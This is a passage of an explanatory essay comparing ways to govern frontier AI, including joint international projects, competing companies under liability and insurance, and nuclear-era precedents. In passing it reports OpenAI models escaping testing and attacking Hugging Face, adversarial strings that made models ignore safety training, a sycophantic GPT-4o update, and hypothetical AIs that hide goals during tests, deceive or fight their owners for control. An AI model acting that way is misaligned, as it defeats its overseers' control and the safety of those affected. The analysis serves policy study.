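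Belfield argues that allies would still restrain the US government, because they would want to see evidence before paying. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, whose funding President Roosevelt's government hid from the vice-president and Congress. The allies' restraint would be strongest early on, while the project needed their money and equipment. Once the model existed, it would be on American soil and under American guard, so an ally that withdrew would leave it in American hands. Belfield ranks the partnership first on misuse, which therefore seems too favorable.

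### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In a design written for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill gives the allies more formal power. He names the design after Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites. A few democracies would first form a bloc to strengthen their bargaining position, then negotiate with the United States. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares.

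The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train frontier models without permission or attack members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. Even India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get only about 0.9%, while a board seat requires an investment of more than 1%. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

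Votes would be proportional to shares, and a simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Together, the founders would have 67% of the votes, just over the two thirds required. But if companies bought all 23% of the shares on sale, and the project left these nonvoting shares out of the count, the American share of the votes would rise from 52% to 67.5% (52/77). The United States would then have two thirds of the votes by itself and would need only the agreement of five other founders. The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the requirement for the founders' agreement.

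The project would own the models but hire a contractor such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build them, so much the same people would build the AI as now. Choosing the contractor and letting companies sell what the project built would both count as major decisions. In member countries, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times GPT-4's total, without the project's approval. MacAskill hopes companies would accept this because the project would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage.

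MacAskill also wants physical checks on the United States, because a country that had just built AGI might ignore a vote. Half of the computing power would be abroad, and the founders would jointly hold the key to the weights. One method he suggests, Shamir's secret sharing, hides a key in a mathematical curve and gives each country one point on it. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Similarly, the curve can be chosen so that any six countries could together recover the key, while five would learn nothing about it. But running the model requires decrypting the weights, and whoever guards the machines it runs on may be able to copy the weights.

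He wants a coalition mainly because it is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship. Members would fear one another and insist on checks, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. If each of the nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting to be one, the chance that at least six would want it is about one in 16,000, compared with one in ten for a country acting alone. The real advantage would be much smaller, because democracies often get into trouble at the same time and the strongest member could bully the rest.

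MacAskill only tentatively favours the project. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he writes that he has become more hesitant since drafting the paper. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only moderately and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

### CERN and open science

People often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. It now has 25 members, which pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two thirds. The council appoints the director-general, who runs the laboratory.

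Equal votes work at CERN partly because a country that loses a vote suffers little harm. CERN's convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results, so a country outvoted on an accelerator can still read the findings. A project racing to build AGI could not publish its methods without giving them to its rivals, and its members would care a great deal about who controlled the model. Belfield therefore rejects CERN as a model for a frontier project, though his phased plan copies its practice of approving one machine at a time. Politics has also affected CERN, which worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War but ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

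CERN is a better model for safety research, since a published method for detecting deception in AI models makes everyone safer, including rivals. Bengio also expects his proposed laboratories to share some of their safety methods with every country. But some safety research also makes models more capable, so members would have to agree on what to keep secret.

### Intelsat and weighted votes

Intelsat began in 1964 with the United States and ten other countries. Only the United States could launch the satellites, but a call across the Atlantic also needed a ground station in Europe, so the Americans had good reason to share the system. Members owned shares in it and voted in proportion to them. Comsat, a private company created by Congress, managed the system and held the American share, which was initially 61%. Important decisions needed a total vote at least 12.5 percentage points above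 the largest member's share, so the United States could block them but needed partners to pass them.

These arrangements were temporary. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40% of the board's votes and tied shares to use of the satellites. The American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s, and Comsat lost its role as manager. MacAskill's treaty is also temporary, and members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

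The United States gave up control of telephone satellites, but giving up control of superintelligence would be harder because superintelligence might let its owner dominate everyone else. The partners' bargaining power would also be different. European ground stations were essential for satellite calls, and Dutch machines are essential for making advanced chips, but Taiwan makes most of those chips. MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founders because he hopes its absence will encourage China to join.

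Intelsat also shows how countries react when the leader withholds something they need. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch France and Germany's Symphonie satellites only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition helped persuade Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane. Belfield's and MacAskill's proposals both rely on denying advanced chips to outsiders, who could respond by making their own. But doing so might take many years because the chips are so difficult to make.

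### Delay, deadlock and leaks

International projects are often slow. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor about ten years later. Its managers now expect research to begin in 2034. Belfield thinks AI institutions could take years or decades to build, although a small pilot with private partners might start sooner. MacAskill would begin with few members and give the United States a majority so that the project could make decisions quickly.

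A slow project can be safe, since it has more time for testing. But if rivals are only months behind, it will soon lose its lead and most of its influence over safety. Both designs therefore depend on stopping everyone else. Belfield's would do this by controlling chips, and MacAskill's through a treaty backed by trade penalties.

Giving more countries a veto makes abuse harder and deadlock more likely. Belfield considered equal votes, votes weighted by contributions, and unanimity. He thought each risked either deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects Washington to decide. MacAskill accepts some risk of deadlock by letting any four founders block a major decision.

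Deadlock can be useful if doing nothing is the safe choice. Under MacAskill's rules, a divided project could not release a model. But starting a training run is not on his list of major decisions, so the United States could begin one without any partner's consent if it followed the project's safety policy, which would need a two-thirds vote. This gap matters because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, before any release.

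The founders' power to shut down the data centres would help here, but MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse to accept it. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. Under either version, a hacker who got into the shutdown system could do a lot of damage.

Sharing the work also gives spies more people to recruit. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union. To reduce this risk, Belfield would keep the machines in the United States under American guard, and he points out that the allies already share highly sensitive intelligence. But strict security would drive away some staff, who might need permission to travel and have to work in cramped, windowless rooms. Putting half of the data centres abroad, as MacAskill proposes, would make those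 centres harder to protect, but it would also make it harder for the United States to take everything.

### China and American consent

Belfield would exclude China because he thinks the risk of espionage is too high, but he would try to reassure it with evidence that the project was hiding no training runs. Under Forethought's design, China could buy shares. Countries that stayed out but behaved well would be offered some of the profits, access to AI, and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. This offer might satisfy China or provoke it, depending partly on whether China believed the promise. Bengio says a treaty would need chips that run only approved code, because AI is mostly software, which is easy to hide. He also mentions the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear energy.

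The United States may be the harder country to persuade. American companies already lead, so its government would give up some control over a technology it could have without partners. Belfield and MacAskill both propose that partners share the cost, but MacAskill's version would save the United States little at first. If the founders paid in proportion to their shares, it would pay 78% (52 of every 67 dollars). Access to foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips seem better reasons to join.

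Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival project, as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. When Belfield wrote in 2024, the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research inspired by CERN. But he doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would defy the United States, which protects them from China. MacAskill admits many of the threats he lists are far outside what governments would consider today, but he expects them to become more credible if leaders come to believe superintelligence is close.

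He thinks a project is most likely to start in that situation, but that American leaders will probably not foresee it. The founders might then have to agree on votes, money and security within months, during a crisis. That is the best argument for working out the details now, even if nobody plans to use them soon.

### The Manchester Compact

The most prominent international proposal of late 2026 would not build anything. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

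- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before passing its own AI law.

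Common rules require less of governments than a joint laboratory does. Nobody has to share model weights or pay for a data centre, and China already belongs to the G20. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that no single global body could handle AI, and that many people expected several overlapping institutions instead. But the United States may not accept even common rules. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that President Trump rejects Burnham's push for global rules, although Britain and the United States are building an AI defence partnership.

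## The case for competing companies under law

Governments that signed a Manchester Compact would set rules for AI developers without choosing among them. Advocates of competition think governments should stop there. They doubt that anyone can identify a trustworthy developer in advance, and a wrong choice would be hard to undo once the chosen developer had no rivals.

### Why not choose the best developer?

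Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that the founders of both companies presented their laboratories as uniquely trustworthy, and argue that market incentives then co-opted both. They want public ownership if investors lose interest. An advocate of competition can instead conclude from the same history that a developer may not stay trustworthy, whoever owns it, so having several developers and relying on none of them is safer.

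Companies already employ most of the people who can train frontier models. They also raise their money from investors who chose to take the risk, so taxpayers lose little if a model fails.

Rivals have a reason to look for each other's faults. Since 2014 Google has run Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws in other companies' software as well as its own. It normally publishes a flaw after 90 days, even if the company responsible hasn't fixed it. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models, and Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. But a rival can test only the models it can use, and it can't see whether another company skipped a test or guarded a copy of its model weights badly.

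Finally, a state that owns no developers can regulate them without losing money on its shares. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suspect that companies offer the government shares because they expect favourable policy worth more in return. Avoiding ownership reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the government still taxes the companies' profits, buys their models for its armed forces and wants to stay ahead of China.

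### Thierer's case against government control

In his June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership of AI companies and "soft" nationalisation, meaning government shareholdings and profit-sharing partnerships. He thinks markets discover which ideas work by letting many companies try and fail, whereas officials would have to pick winners. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and an official choosing a national champion in 2020 could not have chosen Anthropic because it did not exist yet.

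Thierer's second argument is about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually equates the public interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes, and Kahn helped to abolish it. Thierer expects AI companies under government control to compete for officials' favour and then use the rules to keep newcomers out. He thinks this would also cause the United States to lose its lead over other countries.

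Thierer also fears for free speech. The Trump administration has used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and he thinks officials with similar power over AI companies would press them to change what their models tell people. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* makes the same objection to shareholdings. Officials can also interfere without shares. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* cites the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, and asks Congress to forbid federal stakes and limit agencies' existing powers.

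Kahn's experience supports less than Thierer concludes from it. When Congress freed airlines to set their own fares and routes, it left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of their safety. That is a precedent for competition with a strong safety regulator, but Thierer lists licensing and extensive review among the things that would stifle AI. He makes a good case about innovation, favouritism and speech, but writes very little about catastrophe.

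### Single points of failure

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They criticise "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, chip export controls and bans on publishing weights. They think such limits would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper.

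They also argue that the limits would create single points of failure. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping AI in a few hands would be badly prepared if someone stole the weights or a developer's safety methods failed. Only staff at those few developers would have the deep access that some safety research requires.

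In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, which showed the danger of many organizations relying on the same supplier. But rival products can share a flaw too. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of text that made a model ignore its safety training. The same strings often worked on models from OpenAI and Google, but rarely on Anthropic's. Having several developers therefore gave some protection, but less than it would have if their models' flaws were unrelated.

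Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that restrictions delay wide access to similar abilities by at most a few months. They therefore want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Defenders have coped with powerful tools before. Fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it breaks, find flaws on a scale no person could match. These programs have been free for years, and defenders have benefited most from them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that the US government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience needs.

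Narayanan and Kapoor concede more in the original essay, where they write that promoting competition and open models would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend promoting both cautiously and being ready to change course. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that people could keep AI safe through outside controls without making its goals safe. Resilience works well against a hacker or a faulty model because people can repair the damage and learn from it, but it offers much less protection against an AI that could defeat all the defences at once.

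### Bostrom's open global investment model

The most detailed plan for private development comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. One or more companies would build AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom sees this as an improved version of the status quo, and intends it only for the period before full superintelligence.

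In the several-company version, developers compete much as they do now. In the one-company version, the host government helps a single company get far ahead. It might subsidise that company, let it buy its competitors without antitrust action, deny advanced chips to the rest, or even license only that company. Bostrom doesn't choose between the versions. He thinks competition is better if AGI resembles other technologies, and a single company is better if the leader may need to pause for safety work without being overtaken by a less careful competitor.

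That leaves the most important question open. The one-company version still requires choosing a developer, and it gives up competition and most of the power customers would have.

The host government would keep its power to regulate. It could block an unsafe product, vet staff to prevent spying, or halt development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom wants leaders to repeat these promises regularly and, ideally, to write them into laws and treaties.

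He would add penalties for breaking the promises. The company could put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States seized the company. It could also build in remote switches that keep a data centre running only while enough countries send it a coded message. If nine countries held keys and the centre needed messages from four of them, it would stop only if at least six countries withheld theirs.

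Such promises could interfere with safety rules. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion for making them close their nuclear plants early. One of them, Sweden's Vattenfall, had sued under an investment treaty. A government that halted AGI for several years might face far larger claims unless the treaty clearly allowed the halt.

### How shares would spread influence and benefit

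Bostrom would separate the right to profits from voting power. In his illustration, one class of share carries one vote, another ten and a third 1,000. Anyone could buy the first class, but the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. A single country might be limited to owning 20%. Governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own.

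He argues that even this unequal system would be fairer to the world than an American government project, which would leave out the roughly 95.8% of people who aren't American. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits further.

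The comparison is an argument against a purely national project but not against a joint one. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 9% of the world's people, and if all those people held equal stakes, the coefficient would be about 0.91. Votes could also be far more concentrated than profits. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Anthropic's stock market listing has moved the world closer to Bostrom's model since he wrote the paper, but because of the founders' special share, foreign investors mostly bought a claim on profits without influence over the company.

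Wide ownership might also calm the race between countries. In an interview with Gulan Media (2026), Bostrom suggested that Chinese investors could buy shares in American AI companies and Americans could buy shares in Chinese ones, so that each side gained from the other's success. Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives a rough idea of the effect. If two bitter rivals, with an enmity of 1, don't know either side's capability and *μ* = 1, the risk of disaster is 50%. If each side owned 20% of the other's developer, the winner would keep 80% of the prize and the loser would get 20%, which is a quarter as much. Enmity would fall to 0.75 and the risk to about 33%. This estimate is generous because it treats the prize as money, while governments also want military power. Bostrom doesn't expect shares alone to make China abandon its own projects.

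### Bostrom's comparison with state and joint projects

Bostrom opposes a new Manhattan Project mainly because it would put too much power in one place. Under his model, a dangerous system could go ahead only if both the company and the government allowed it, whereas a secret state project would need only the government's consent. Civilian courts and investors would also be watching the company. However, the company's veto is weaker when there are several companies. As Bostrom notes, if one refuses to build a harmful product, another may sell it.

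He thinks an AGI version of CERN would be slow to set up, expensive for governments and bad at keeping secrets. Like his own model, it would not stop anyone else from building AGI unless governments added a ban. His model requires less new legislation, and AI companies and their investors are more likely to accept it.

He also sees private shareholders as an advantage, because rich and powerful people in many countries would own part of the company and would resist any government that tried to seize it. Some history supports this view. The United States agreed during the Second World War to continue atomic cooperation with Britain afterwards, but Congress ended it in 1946. Foreign investors, by contrast, can claim compensation in American courts if the government takes their property.

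But the influential shareholders Bostrom is counting on to prevent confiscation may also resist a safety rule that would lower the value of their shares. These shareholders might include the politicians responsible for regulation.

Forethought thinks a joint international project would be more likely to have a monopoly than regulated private companies would, and so would leave more time for safety. It lists concentrated power and less innovation as the disadvantages.

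### Criticisms and Bostrom's answers

One objection that LessWrong forum readers raised to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* was that nobody can rely on the US government's promises under President Trump. Bostrom replied in 2025 that foreigners still buy plenty of American assets, which suggests that they trust American property law more than other American commitments. The export controls of June 2026 took no one's shares, but they showed that a foreigner could own part of a company and still lose access to its best models overnight.

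China protects investors less reliably. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version less likely to happen, not less desirable.

*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* summarises Wei Dai's objection that the model would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom thought it would be wrong to confiscate what people had earned under the existing rules, but he would accept higher taxes, such as an extra ten percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the total rate stayed well below 100%. Such taxes would address some of the unfairness of past gains, but they would do little to change what future founders expect to earn, since most of an enormous fortune would remain.

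Other readers complained that the plan did nothing to prevent an AI, or a company using one, from taking over the world. Bostrom replied that every way of building AGI carries this danger, and that his plan at least gives the company and the government a chance to stop. A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team disagreed, arguing that an international halt would prevent the dangerous system from existing. Bostrom accepted that his model does not suit anyone who wants to stop AGI altogether, and said he was not firmly committed to it.

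Bostrom concedes that if AI went quickly from human ability to far beyond it, legislators could not keep up, and executives would have to make many decisions on their own judgement. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, or officials working inside the company. He also writes that the outcome would depend increasingly on the values and competence of the people in charge. The plan would start by relying on property law but would then depend on trustworthy people, as the alternatives do.

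### What customers can see

Hansmann's theory of contract failure has already suggested why customers may do little to make AI safe. How much they can do depends on the kind of failure:

| What goes wrong | Can the customer tell? | Who suffers? |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives wrong answers or writes broken code | Usually, and soon | The customer |
| The developer leaks the customer's data | Often only later | The customer |
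| The model helps a criminal make a weapon | Partly, by testing what it refuses | Mostly other people |
| A spy steals the weights | No | Mostly other people |
| The model hides a dangerous goal during tests | No | Possibly everyone |

In April 2025 users complained that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o far too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. That August the company removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company responded quickly both times, but customers don't always want what is good for them.

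Customers may also forgive a failure they can see. CrowdStrike reported keeping 97% of its subscription business in the quarter after its faulty update. Changing security software is expensive, and customers may have judged that a rival could make the same mistake. A business that has built its products around one AI model is in a similar position. Large customers can insist on audits before they buy, which helps if the auditors can get the information they need.

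### How liability works, and where it stops

Liability can make a company careful even when its customers know nothing about the risks. Suppose a $10 million precaution would prevent a 1% chance of $5 billion in harm. The expected benefit to the public is $50 million, so a company that had to pay for all the harm would save money by taking the precaution. But if victims could prove the model's role in only a tenth of the harm, the precaution would reduce the company's expected liability by just $5 million, and the company would save money by skipping it.

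Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a frontier model, so a court may look at what other developers do, and they may all do too little. Strict liability makes the company pay even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of, and to hold back a product that is dangerous however carefully it is made.

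The law works best when the victims are easy to identify and the company can pay them. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It would be much harder to trace an epidemic to a particular model, especially if a criminal had used several. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two limits of liability: causes can be uncertain, and liability may discourage useful work.

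The legal scholar Kolt (2024) thinks AI developers are unlikely to pay for all the harm they cause. For the largest disasters that is almost certain, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, as the example of the $1 trillion company showed. The economist Steven Shavell called this *The Judgment Proof Problem* in a 1986 paper. It affects the size of a disaster as well as its likelihood. If a company would go bankrupt either way, its owners gain nothing from a precaution that would reduce the damage from $10 trillion to $3 trillion.

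Bostrom's wide shareholding could help a little with this. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, including a $1 trillion AI developer. A disaster that ruined the developer and wiped $5 trillion off other listed companies would cost the fund $10 billion on the developer and $50 billion on the others. The fund therefore has a much stronger reason to want caution than a founder whose whole fortune is in the developer. But under most AI companies' share structures, founders have far more influence than pension funds.

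### Insurance and near misses

A government could also require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause. The insurer would charge more for a dangerous model, so the company would pay for the risk every year, before anything went wrong. Insurers also have a reason to inspect. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured, at a time when explosions regularly killed people.

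Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and a single one could ruin the insurer too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. All the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion in capital that year, according to the broker Aon. A $10 trillion disaster would cost more than ten times that. Governments dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by capping what the industry had to pay.

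Another approach is to charge heavily for accidents that were nearly much worse. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in cases where a company can pay, to reflect the risk it took of causing harm too great for it to pay for. A reader of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* described a formula for this by the economist Robin Hanson, *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*. *D* is what the company owes and *H* is the harm. *M* is a fixed amount that applies even if the harm is tiny, and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* counts how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

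- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Suppose *M* is $10 million, *F* is 3, and agents that escape from a test do $5 million of damage in a case that meets four of the conditions. The company would owe ($10 million + $5 million) × 3⁴, or about $1.2 billion. The company could afford that, and it might be enough to change how it runs its tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default, said he could see such a rule helping if every country enforced it.

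Legislators would still have to choose *M* and *F* with little evidence. Such large penalties would also give developers a strong reason to conceal near misses. When agents break a rule without leaving the developer's own computers, there is nobody outside the company to bring a lawsuit.

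## What nuclear energy and biology show about public control

Governments have already had charge of technologies that could kill millions of people. Nuclear energy and biology are both dual-use, meaning they have peaceful and destructive uses. Most of the arrangements people now propose for AI have precedents in these two fields, including a plan for an international authority, a national monopoly, self-restraint by researchers, and state custody of the most dangerous materials.

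### Why an atomic authority would own the plants

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department asked five men to work out how the world might control the technology. David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned power company, chaired the group. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb, was its main scientific adviser, and the other three were business executives. The group's proposal is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work.

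In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and three colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the idea that countries should outlaw the bomb and let inspectors enforce the ban. Most people who had thought about the problem wanted this, and so did the five men before their seven weeks of study. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs, so a peaceful programme and a military one look alike for most of their course. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what a government intended to do with material it was allowed to have.

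Inspectors would also fall behind new technology. They couldn't search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, so they would need to know as much as the people running the plants. Few experts that good would want to spend their careers checking meters and looking for bad faith. Guarding a single uranium enrichment plant might take 300 inspectors. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

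The group therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium, run the refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. This would make inspection much easier, because a uranium mine opened by anyone except the authority would be a "red light" whatever the owner's intentions.

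Barnard and colleagues made an early version of the argument from incentives. They concluded that no safeguard could make the dangerous work safe regardless of what its operators wanted, so the world had to choose the operators. They expected an international staff to have better motives than national staffs because it would have no rival to beat, and they thought the chance to develop a new science would attract good people.

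They were vaguer about how to keep the authority itself honest, writing only that its accountability would need "extraordinary care and ingenuity". But in case it failed, they proposed spreading its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if governments seized what was on their soil, none would be far ahead of the others. MacAskill's proposal to keep half of an AI project's computing power outside the United States has the same purpose.

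### Baruch's changes and Stalin's bomb

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch rewrote it first. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, suggest that vanity was one reason, since he had refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, he kept the authority but added terms that the Soviet Union was bound to dislike:

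- No great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a country that broke the rules.
- Offenders would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment".
- The United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only after the system of control was working. The original report had left the timing open.

Baruch also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and left room for private companies to mine it. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of Soviet uranium and of Soviet scientific progress, and that the plan required it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Wallace also thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war with it whatever the Security Council did.

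Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would destroy all their bombs within three months and set up controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic commission endorsed Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

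Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed however well its supporters had handled it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed to the Soviets like a way to spy on them. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. One could still blame Baruch, because the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the original version, according to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory.

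Many American officials were also in no hurry to share control, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had acknowledged that any plan for international control would probably end the American lead sooner, which is hard to accept for a country that feels safe. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

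The leading AI developers are only months ahead of their rivals, so they have less to give up than the United States did under the Baruch Plan. But their governments may not see it that way, and an AI authority would still have to take over dangerous work from its most powerful member. The Baruch Plan failed because of this problem, which CERN and Intelsat never faced.

In 1957 governments created a weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them. This is close to the system Barnard and colleagues had rejected, and in some ways it has worked better than they predicted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but nine have them today. Satellites and air sampling, which nobody in 1946 could count on, have helped inspectors.

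But the agency missed a secret Iraqi programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most of the countries that accepted inspection had also promised not to build a bomb, and many had American or Soviet protection. The agency had no power to stop the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was the race that worried Barnard and colleagues most. The number of nuclear warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

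The point about expertise also seems to apply to AI. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI after its models attacked Hugging Face. They were a very small inspection team by the standards of 1946, and they relied on the company's staff to explain how its systems worked.

### A civilian monopoly

While the United Nations was debating, Congress created a national authority. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave nearly all American nuclear technology to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians appointed by the president. This arrangement closely resembled the government project that some people now want for AI. The state owned the materials and kept the research secret, and companies worked under contract. Lilienthal became the first chairman.

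Supporters of the law had fought hard to keep the army from running the commission, but under civilian control its main job was still to make bombs. In 1949 its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead anyway, and in 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board for an AGI project would have binding powers, which Oppenheimer's committee lacked, but a president who wanted a weapon badly enough would look for ways around them.

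In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the country had no urgent need for the electricity. Officials mostly feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, and one commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". The agency therefore had a strong reason to hurry even though it had no shareholders.

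The new law required the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage a nuclear industry, and protect the public from that industry's hazards. Commissioner Willard Libby said the greatest danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". He and his colleagues cared about accidents, partly because a bad one could ruin the industry. But they were more willing to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems in time than that companies would build reactors without encouragement.

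### The reactor near Detroit

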